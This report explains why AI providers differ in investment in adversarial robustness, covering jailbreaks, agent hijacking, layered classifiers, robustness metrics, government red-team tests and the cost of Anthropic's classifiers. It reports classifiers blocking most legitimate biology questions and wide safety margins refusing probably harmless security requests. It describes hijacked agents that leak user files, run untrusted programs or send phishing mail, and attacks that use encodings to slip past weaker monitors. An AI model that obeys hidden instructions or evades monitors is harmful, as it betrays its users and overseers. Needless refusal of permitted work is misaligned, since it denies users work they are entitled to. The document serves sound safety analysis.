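# Why AI providers differ in how much they invest in adversarial robustness

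## Attacks, safeguards and who bears the loss

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI model and its safeguards hold up when someone deliberately tries to make them fail. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Safeguards are technical measures, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring, meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Their results vary widely among providers, the companies that develop models and release them or offer them as a service. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes two systems released six months apart, one that an expert broke in ten minutes and another that took over seven hours.

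The Institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort and money companies put into building, testing and deploying defences. If that is right, weak robustness is largely a matter of priorities. The Institute bases this on its own experience of testing, but it names no companies and gives no spending figures, so outsiders cannot check the claim directly.

### Two attacks and their victims

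A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and the attacker is the user. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a toxin has what they wanted, and the provider collects its usual fee, but the people in danger had no part in the exchange. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of models by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites lone actors who used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, a terrorist group that used them in its daily operations, and states that used them for cyberattacks. These are cases of misuse in general and may not all have involved a jailbreak.

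Testers care most about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one can stop searching for others. A universal jailbreak is a reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. There is no agreed definition of "most". Timm and colleagues require success on at least 75% of a domain's requests, while the UK AI Security Institute asks for answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

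An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by opening email, browsing the web or running code. In agent hijacking, also commonly called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and these make the agent act against its user. The weakness is structural because the model receives the developer's instructions and the outside data in a single input, with no firm boundary between what it should obey and what it should only read.

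*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post first published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows what a victim can lose. CAISI's staff tried to hijack an agent running on a Claude model from October 2024. They frequently got it to download and run an untrusted program on a stand-in for the user's computer, or to send the user's cloud files to a stranger. In such a case, the loss falls on the user and the deployer, the business or person who built the agent on the provider's model.

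Some attacks don't fit this split by victim. In another of CAISI's scenarios, the hijacked agent sent phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet, which spreads the harm to outsiders, and a jailbroken customer-service bot can embarrass the shop that runs it. The split still matters for incentives, because the victim of a hijacking is often a paying customer who can complain or change supplier, while the victim of a jailbreak usually has no contract with anyone involved. Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, says that developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks from their models. A later section uses an economic model to examine how far that weakens a provider's reasons to spend.

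### One request through a layered defence

Suppose a user asks a hosted chatbot for help making a dangerous pathogen spread more easily. A careful provider relies on a layered defence, in which an attack must get past several safeguards in sequence.

The earliest safeguard, refusal training, was in place before the user typed anything. The provider adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, so that it declines requests of this kind. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and the provider trains the model to give answers like the ones they rated well. Providers also attack their own models and train them to refuse the requests that got through. Refusal training stops most blunt requests, but *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim edition of the same international report, notes how hard it is to specify the wanted behaviour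 precisely enough to hold across everything people ask.

When a user tries a jailbreak, an input classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller model, scores the incoming text and blocks it if the score is too high. If the text passes, the main model may start to answer, and an output classifier scores the answer. This second check can catch a harmful reply to a question that looked innocent. Both classifiers also sometimes block harmless requests, an error called a false refusal. Microbiologists will encounter more false refusals than poets, and tightening the threshold makes these errors more frequent.

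Account monitoring works more slowly. A single odd question means little, but forty in an evening may lead the provider to ban the account or ask who is behind it. The last safeguard is patching, in which a provider that learns of a working jailbreak retrains the model, updates a classifier or withdraws the model. Because users reach the model only through the provider's servers, the fix covers all of them at once.

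Three layers of safeguards that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand, provided that they fail independently. Attackers look for ways to make them fail together. The UK AI Security Institute mentions one way, which is to use a language or encoding that the main model can process but a weaker monitoring model cannot, so the exchange gets past the monitor.

All of this describes a closed model, which users reach only through the provider's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Downloading the weights affects each layer.

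| Layer | Where it sits | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Comes along, but further training can strip it out cheaply |
| Input classifier | Around the model | Optional: whoever runs the copy can leave it off |
| Output classifier | Around the model | Optional in the same way |
| Account monitoring | The provider's accounts | Gone: there is no account to watch |
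| Patching | The provider's servers | A corrected version can follow, but old copies go on working |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last row with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained to disable safeguards. They think no safeguard survives enough retraining and that the realistic aim is to make retraining burdensome.

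The table describes people who run a private copy of an open-weight model, because a company that hosts one for its own customers can put classifiers and monitoring back around it. A provider can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which holds up better than refusal training after the model is downloaded (see the section on defending public weights).

### Three ways to measure robustness

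The most common figure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. These two shares can differ because models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same input can fail now and succeed a minute later. Suppose a jailbreak works 5% of the time on a given request. If attempts are independent, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability of about 0.40. For a success probability p and K attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The same attack on the same model can therefore appear as 5% in a table that counts attempts and as 40% in one that counts requests on which any of ten attempts worked.

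*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring attack was allowed 392 responses per request to find a success, while the other was allowed one. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

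The formula is accurate only if attempts are independent. If the 5% arises because one request in twenty always gets through and the other nineteen never do, trying each request ten times leaves the rate at 5%. Actual results tend to fall between these two cases. When CAISI tried five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts with a 57% chance on every task would have raised it to nearly 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. An attacker who learns from each failure can exceed the formula's rate.

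Even so, repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old and small open-weight model, without a jailbreak. Their stricter automated judge counted no harmful answers when they sent each request once, but counted harmful answers to half of the requests when they sent each one 100 times.

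The choice of judge affects the measured success rate at least as much as the number of attempts does. For one family of attacks, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 96.0% when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a second model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. For one of the three target models, 31 of 50 selected replies returned the request in English without answering it. The test requests can also be misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a widely used set of "harmful" requests included a question about adult dating apps. The success rate does not measure severity either, so a hijacked agent that sends a harmless email counts the same as one that runs a malicious program.

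Another measure is how many hours a skilled red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, needs to find a universal jailbreak. Unlike a success rate, this measure reflects the work of searching and adapting. But it usually comes from a few people and a few searches, so luck and prior knowledge strongly affect it. The UK AI Security Institute's testers, for example, got their ten-minute result with a vulnerability that was already public. The Institute also sometimes tests versions whose safeguards differ from those on the public product. The hours cover only the time needed to discover a jailbreak. Once the finder posts it online, the next person may need only minutes, until the provider patches it.

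Timm and colleagues estimate a dollar cost instead. They imagine a thrifty attacker with a large pool of candidate jailbreaks, who tests each one on eight requests, drops it unless at least half succeed, and runs the survivors on about a hundred requests to confirm that they are universal. The expected bill is roughly

price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate,

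with a correction for candidates that are near-copies of one another. If no universal jailbreak turns up, the method yields a lower bound: what an attacker would probably have to spend if one exists in the pool.

The dollar figure is only a rough estimate of what an attacker would pay. It assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and it leaves out methods that adapt to the target's replies. Changing only the size of the initial screen moved the median estimate for Grok 4.5 between $122 and $925, although the ranking of the models did not change. The estimate is also proportional to the price per attempt, so if a provider halves its prices and changes nothing else, the estimated cost of breaking its model also halves.

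None of the three measures shows whether the harmful help is useful. Timm and colleagues check that an answer is specific and on topic, but not that it is correct, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that compliance may be a poor guide to risk.

### Open, small, cheap and badly defended

A model's openness, size, price and defences are separate properties, though people often treat them as if they went together. Openness depends on who holds the weights. Size is the number of parameters, which is only loosely related to capability. Price is what a customer pays per use. Testing how well a model is defended means attacking it.

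A model's robustness doesn't follow reliably from whether it is closed, how large it is or how capable it is. All the models that Timm and colleagues tested were closed flagships from large companies, yet the cost of breaking them differed by more than a hundredfold, so a closed model can be badly defended. Models of the same size can also differ. Nguyen and colleagues sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to two open-weight models of 7 billion parameters each. According to their stricter judge, one model gave harmful answers to 24% of requests and the other gave none. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a hard science exam with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). This is evidence against the hope that more capable models will resist attacks without added safeguards, but it doesn't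 prove that spending explains the rest of the variation.

Price is the hardest of the four to interpret. A model may be cheap because it is small, because its provider runs it efficiently or accepts a thin margin, or because the provider doesn't pay for classifiers. Only the last reason bears on robustness, and buyers can't tell from the price which one applies. The one firm link is between openness and defence, because a private copy runs without the layers in the table above, however much the provider spent on them. Even then, the size of the gap depends on which closed models are compared, since the Institute found that open-weight models were broken about as quickly as closed models from less careful providers.

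### What providers spend

Investment in robustness covers more than a security budget. It includes the salaries of people who build safeguards and of those who test them by attacking, whether in-house or under contract. It also includes computing, because classifiers run on ordinary traffic as well as on attacks; the section on Anthropic's classifiers gives the amount. Robustness takes time too. Timm and colleagues trace the strongest defences they tested to more than a year of repeated attack and repair, which a late starter cannot quickly match, and a provider that delays a release to fix a weakness gives its rivals those weeks to get ahead. Providers also lose customers who leave after too many false refusals.

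A provider can also pay for research on a defence and still sell a model without it. The UK AI Security Institute observes that companies choose which of their systems get their most advanced safeguards.

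## The UK AI Security Institute's tests: hours needed to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has two kinds of evidence for its view that effort decides how robust a model is: the time its own experts needed to break particular systems, and a public competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models. AISI presented both in December 2025, in the safeguards chapter of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Xander Davies (2025) gave several time figures that the chapter leaves out. AISI also lists Davies by name in the report, so his talk is not an independent check on it.

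In the timed tests, AISI's staff act as attackers, look for a universal jailbreak and record how long the search takes. They can start with advantages that no outsider has. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off some of its enforcement for them. An outsider lacks this access and can lose their account partway through the search. AISI's reported hours therefore show how long a well-informed expert takes, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

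### Ten minutes against seven hours

The ten-minute and seven-hour results mentioned earlier come from two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. On each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. A publicly known vulnerability still worked on the earlier system, but the expert had to invent a new attack for the later one. The two attacks worked about equally well, but the second took roughly forty times as long to find.

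According to AISI, such gains came after several companies added layers of safeguards. These included Deliberative Alignment, OpenAI's safety-training technique, and Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's real-time monitoring, which the next section covers. Companies also worked harder to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

The ratio of forty could easily have been different, though. The ten-minute result depended on one public attack that the provider had not blocked. Blocking it might have raised the time to one hour or to five without any deeper change in the defences. The ratio may also be too low. Davies says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so the people who needed seven hours were probably better equipped than those who needed ten minutes. We can't tell from two searches on two systems which effect is larger. Davies himself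 calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

### Provider, category and access to the weights

AISI also compares attack times by provider, by kind of harmful request, and by the attacker's access to the model's weights. A chart in the chapter shows all three comparisons, and Davies gives approximate times for two of them.

| What differs | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
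|---|---|---|
| Provider (recent models, biological misuse) | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Category of request (same model) | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Access to weights | Open-weight model: very fast, no time given | Well-defended closed model: no time given |

The comparison between categories is the best evidence for AISI's view. Both times come from the same model, so neither size nor general capability can explain a gap of about thirty times. AISI attributes the gap both to how the provider defended each category and to some categories being harder to defend. A company may build a monitoring model that looks only for biological misuse, which leaves other requests to weaker layers. But a category with few innocent uses is also easier to block without annoying customers. Few people have a good reason to ask how to make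 a pathogen spread more easily, while security staff ask every day how to find flaws in software. Equal spending on every category would therefore not close the gap.

Safeguards can also be uneven within a single category of misuse. AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

The gap between categories also explains why public accounts of jailbreaking seem to contradict each other. Davies points out that a new model can look very robust in its system card, where the provider reports its own and others' tests, while people post toxic outputs from it online soon after release. Those outputs may come from categories that are less heavily defended than the one the system card describes.

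The comparison between providers is the most relevant to investment, but it is harder to interpret. The request category is the same and both models are recent, yet one took about ten times as long to break. AISI attributes such differences mainly to effort, and its testers are in a good position to judge because they work closely with several of these companies. However, the two unnamed models also differ in training data, design and perhaps the type of access the testers had.

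AISI gives no times for open-weight models. According to the written summary accompanying Davies's talk, they are 15 times easier to compromise, but that figure is not in the transcript. The section on models with public weights explains why they are hard to defend. A closed model can have a related weakness if its provider lets customers fine-tune it or offers an interface without some of the usual safeguards.

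### The competition with Gray Swan

AISI's expert tests involve few people and systems, but its competition with Gray Swan, an AI security company, involved far more of both. Gray Swan and AISI describe the competition in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes. AISI sponsored it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants attacked agents running on 22 models from eight companies without knowing which model they faced.

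The organisers built 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a forbidden result for the attacker to bring about. In one, the attacker had to get another patient's records from a medical clerk agent that was supposed to keep them private. In another, the attacker had to talk a sales agent into charging ten times the legal price for insulin. Some attacks went through the chat, while others hid instructions in material the agent read. Automated judges scored the submissions, and AISI's experts could review appeals.

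Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The organisers' main figure is the share of user sessions that ended in a successful attack, which was 12.7%. Attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and hidden instructions in 27.1%. Claude models had the lowest rates, but participants made every model break its rules on every behaviour they targeted.

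A contest like this compares models unevenly, because people may try harder or use better attacks against some models than others. OpenAI's o3, for example, was added late, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. The organisers therefore selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours, and with ten attacks the rate rose to nearly 100% for most models.

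Gray Swan has since held further rounds on agent hijacking, an attack covered in the section on agents. The most recent was in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection.

### How much capability explains

To see whether more capable models resist attacks better, AISI plotted each model's average resistance to the selected attacks against its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The R² of 0.097 from this plot means that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounts for about 10% of the variation in resistance, a correlation of about 0.31. Davies says the trend is positive, so more capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better, but the improvement was small compared with the fortyfold difference in expert time.

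Individual models fit the same pattern. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* compares OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which have similar capabilities but substantially different attack success rates. It also compares GPT-4o with GPT-4.5, which is about ten times larger and scored better on capability tests but did not show a matching gain in robustness.

These results went against a hope that Davies recalls from when he entered the field, that somewhat smarter models might understand a situation well enough that nobody could get harmful answers out of them. The competition also gave little support to other researchers' suggestion that a model might be more robust if it had more computing time to reason before answering. Reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made a negligible difference to o3-mini.

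The correlation is reported to three decimal places but is less certain than that. If AISI's plot covers the 19 models that faced the selected attacks, a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.17 to 0.67. The data would then be compatible with anything from no relationship to one in which capability accounts for 45% of the variation. This range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the models as independent, but the organisers found that models from the same provider tend to share weaknesses.

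### Whether effort explains the rest

Even if capability accounts for only a tenth of the variation, the other nine tenths includes differences in design and training data, the choice of attacks and chance, as well as any effect of effort. AISI's plot includes no measure of effort or spending. The small positive trend could even result from effort, if the companies with the most capable models also spend the most on defending them.

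The competition also measured something different from the expert tests. A classifier designed to detect questions about pathogens would be unlikely to flag an agent disclosing the wrong patient's file. For the selected attacks, the organisers took ones that had worked on one model and tried them on others, whereas an expert with seven hours adapts to the system being tested. So the R² figure is weak evidence about the layered defences that, according to AISI, produced the biggest gains.

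Better evidence comes from cases where a provider's robustness changed after it changed its defences. In one case, government testers found a universal jailbreak that got past Anthropic's detection methods. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it did more than patch that one attack. This shows the kind of work involved, but not how much robustness improved.

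On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests for hacking, GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques and, in its safety overview for Astra, also points to its programme of testing for jailbreaks and fixing what the testers find. But Astra is more capable as well as more heavily trained, and OpenAI wrote the test, so these figures can't cleanly separate effort from capability either.

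AISI is probably right that targeted work matters more than general capability, since the thirtyfold gap within a single model is hard to explain otherwise. It is much less clear that the weaker providers are behind because they lack money. They may lack people who know how to build these defences, they may have started late, or they may have decided that their customers would not tolerate the false refusals. Any of these would look like low effort to a tester who measures only the hours. To tell them apart, someone would need the providers' spending and staffing figures alongside attack times for named models.

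### Results from 2026

By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the known results from 2026 are the same. In the system card for GPT-5.5, released in April, OpenAI reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final ones because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI provided. OpenAI says that the launch version blocked all the verified severe jailbreaks from its other outside testers, but that does not show how long AISI would have needed to find a new one.

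Six hours is a long time for a domain other than biology. Davies had said that the model in his example took about ten minutes to break for other harmful requests. The models differ and he did not say which categories he meant, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that at least one provider has extended its heavier defences to hacking.

AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of pre-launch testing of the later GPT-5.6, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. In February 2026, AISI also announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such automation makes expert hours a less useful measure, because an attacker with such a tool pays mainly for computing and model access.

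It is unconfirmed whether AISI has broken every system it tested in 2026. Its list of red-team posts up to 23 November includes none announcing a jailbreak test of GPT-6 Astra or of the Claude models released in 2026. A post on Astra covers attacks the model carried out unprompted in simulations. AISI also doesn't get to test every leading model before release. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic left AISI out of the testing of Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI had listed no second edition of the Trends Report by 26 October 2026, so the times from 2025 appear to be its most recent broad comparison of providers.

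### The adaptation buffer

According to AISI, strong safeguards delay misuse even if experts can break every system, which gives a company a reason to pay to raise the time needed from ten minutes to seven hours. The cost of building a model with any given capability has fallen quickly in the past, as developers found better algorithms and used computing more efficiently. A dangerous skill that only the most advanced model has today will later appear in cheaper models from many developers, some of whom will defend them badly or not at all. Strong defences on the leading models can't prevent this, but they can delay the point at which the skill becomes cheaply and widely available to people who would misuse it.

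The delay is part of what AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders know of a capability, or see it coming, and when malicious actors can make practical use of it. During that time, people can put the capability to good use, governments can strengthen their rules, and possible targets can prepare. For hacking, defenders might use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

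The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long the buffer from defending a closed model might last. In December 2025, AISI used outside data on general capabilities to estimate the lag at four to eight months. In mid-2026, it tested hacking skills and found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag in hacking had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so the buffer seems to be shrinking for hacking.

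The buffer mostly delays attackers with less skill or patience, because a skilled group with seven hours to spare may get through the best defences on the day of release. Its length also depends on the other providers that reach the same capability. Suppose a well-defended model acquires a dangerous skill in January and an open-weight model matches it in July. The defences then delay attackers by about six months. If a rival's closed model reaches the same level in March and takes half an hour to break, many attackers need to wait only until then. The careful provider has still paid for its classifiers and lost some customers to false refusals, but its rival has cut the benefit to the public from six months to two.

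## Anthropic's classifiers: what a layered defence costs

The most detailed public figures on what a careful provider pays for defence come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It has published two papers on Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a version that added almost a quarter to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a version that removed most of that added cost. Staff are still expensive, and the classifiers still block some legitimate work.

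### From written rules to a filter

Anthropic starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that permit some kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbid others, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes questions in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers. The researchers create more examples by translating these, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They add harmless questions from contractors so that the filter also learns what to let through, then train language models on the whole collection to distinguish permitted content from forbidden content. If a new danger appears, staff can rewrite the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

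The 2025 design used an input classifier and an output classifier. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimated whether the whole answer would turn out harmful, so that the system could cut it off midway.

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added, using a random sample of prompts from people who had attacked the system. Against a model with refusal training alone, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier lowered this to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16%, probably because many attackers' rewording had removed much of the harmful meaning from their questions. Refusal training therefore made little difference on these prompts, and the classifiers accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

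### The robust version and the affordable version

The 2025 paper reports strong resistance to human attackers in a prototype, but modest drawbacks in a different system. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (prizes for reporting flaws), to try to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions in detail with a single jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their reports answered all ten questions, even when an answer with half the detail of an unguarded model's counted as a success. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's public site, which made it unusable as a product.

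The affordable system came later and covered only chemical weapons. It added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. In automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. But the refusal rate depended heavily on how much the rules covered. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider rules, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

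In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded Claude model, close to the affordable system, online for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web summary of the paper, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier to break than a real product in two respects: an automated grader gave participants feedback on each answer, and Anthropic didn't patch the classifiers during the week.

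### How the computing cost fell

Further testing exposed attacks that hid the harmful meaning, so neither the question nor the answer looked dangerous alone. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. It was harder to beat but needed 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced.

Anthropic first reduced the compute needed by using a cascade. A small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one that decides whether to block them. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a second check. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A factor of three came from the updated second-stage classifier, so the small classifier contributed less to the reduction than the overall figure suggests. The small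 classifier still had to process all the traffic, and it accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As Claude processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe turns them into a score for harmfulness:

score = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

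The probe is harder to train than the formula suggests, because each training label applies to a whole exchange and a harmful exchange can begin with harmless sentences. The researchers therefore give the most weight to errors at the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so that it isn't penalised for giving a harmless opening a low score. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word is less likely to trigger the probe.

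If the probe's score passes a threshold, as it does for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The decision is then based on a weighted average of the two scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The probe and the classifier make less similar mistakes than two ordinary classifiers do, so they are closer to the independent layers assumed in the first section's arithmetic.

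We can trace the saving from the published figures. In the cascade, the second stage alone cost about 6.4% as much as the whole 2025 design while it handled 10% of traffic. At 5.5% of traffic, its cost falls to 3.5% of the 2025 design's, which equals the entire reported cost of the final system.

| Design | Computing (2025 design = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty programme | Share of live traffic refused |
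|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as high-risk here if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

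The computing figures are convincing because they roughly agree. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, and 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%.

The robustness figures are weaker evidence. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours of work. If the system had been no better than the rebuilt 2025 design, they would have found 3.7 on average in that many attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The differences among the last three rows could easily be due to chance. The zero for the plain cascade also excludes universal jailbreaks that experts outside the bounty programme found with substantial effort and automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote.

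Anthropic claims that refusals fell by 87%, comparing the 0.05% in the last row with the 0.38-point rise measured in 2025. Refusals fell by only about a third relative to the rebuilt 2025 design, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. All these percentages are shares of total traffic, so they may include refusals of some real attacks.

### OpenAI's topic filter

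OpenAI also screens in two stages. It used this approach for ChatGPT agent, a product launched in July 2025 that carries out tasks for users on the web, and later for GPT-5. A light topic filter picks out conversations on high-harm subjects such as biology, and only those go to a more compute-intensive classifier. Cunningham and colleagues note that their own first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead.

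A topic filter is probably easier to build, since recognising biology should be simpler than recognising an attack. But it sends every biology question for a second check, including a student's homework. The check needn't block the student, so the drawback is mostly extra computing, which rises with the share of customers who work in biology. A provider that sells mainly to drug companies would save little computing by using a topic filter.

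### Prizes, testers and staff

Prizes are a small part of the cost. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the 2025 bounty programme, about $20 for each estimated hour of attack, and $55,000 for the public demo, about $15 an hour. Such testing is cheap because most participants win little or nothing. For the later systems, Anthropic raised the maximum payout to between $25,000 and $35,000. Outside organisations, including Gray Swan, FAR.AI, AISI and CAISI, also helped by attacking various versions.

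Staff cost far more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and credits 14 of them with work on infrastructure. This work matters because an error in the code around an excellent classifier can cancel its benefit. In the 2025 bounty programme, one person seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

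Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the model's June 2026 launch by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also announced a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Later in 2026 it moved more than 100 other employees to safety projects and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Most of that shouldn't count as spending on jailbreak defence, because the projects include protecting the model's weights from theft and aligning the model with human values.

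Monitoring also has a commercial cost. Some business customers want zero data retention, where the provider keeps no record of their conversations, but Anthropic needs records to spot stolen accounts and misuse that develops slowly. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise that the company developed with more than 100 customers. The records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, where Anthropic's safeguards can use them. The system was due to arrive in stages from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with zero retention, so Anthropic presumably accepted weaker monitoring to keep their business.

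### The work that gets blocked

A refusal rate of 0.05% can still affect some users heavily, because refusals don't fall evenly. Suppose that 1% of a million conversations concern biology and that all 500 refusals fall on those 10,000. Biologists would then have 5% of those conversations refused, while nearly everyone else would see no refusals. These shares are invented, but Fable 5 showed how concentrated refusals can be.

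Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead, so the user still gets a reply, but of lower quality.

At launch the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. In effect, biologists went without answers to most of their questions so that everyone else could use the model sooner. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained it, which cut biology blocks by about 85%. After that, questions about symptoms and lab results mostly got through, but questions about virology, toxicology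 and molecular design did not. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Security researchers have had similar trouble. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block a band of probably harmless requests, called a safety margin, so that an attack that gets slightly past the filter still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Two system cards from September 2026 report wider margins. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to the model having become better at hacking, though it reports fewer false refusals than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes its wider margin as temporary while the company works on false refusals. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

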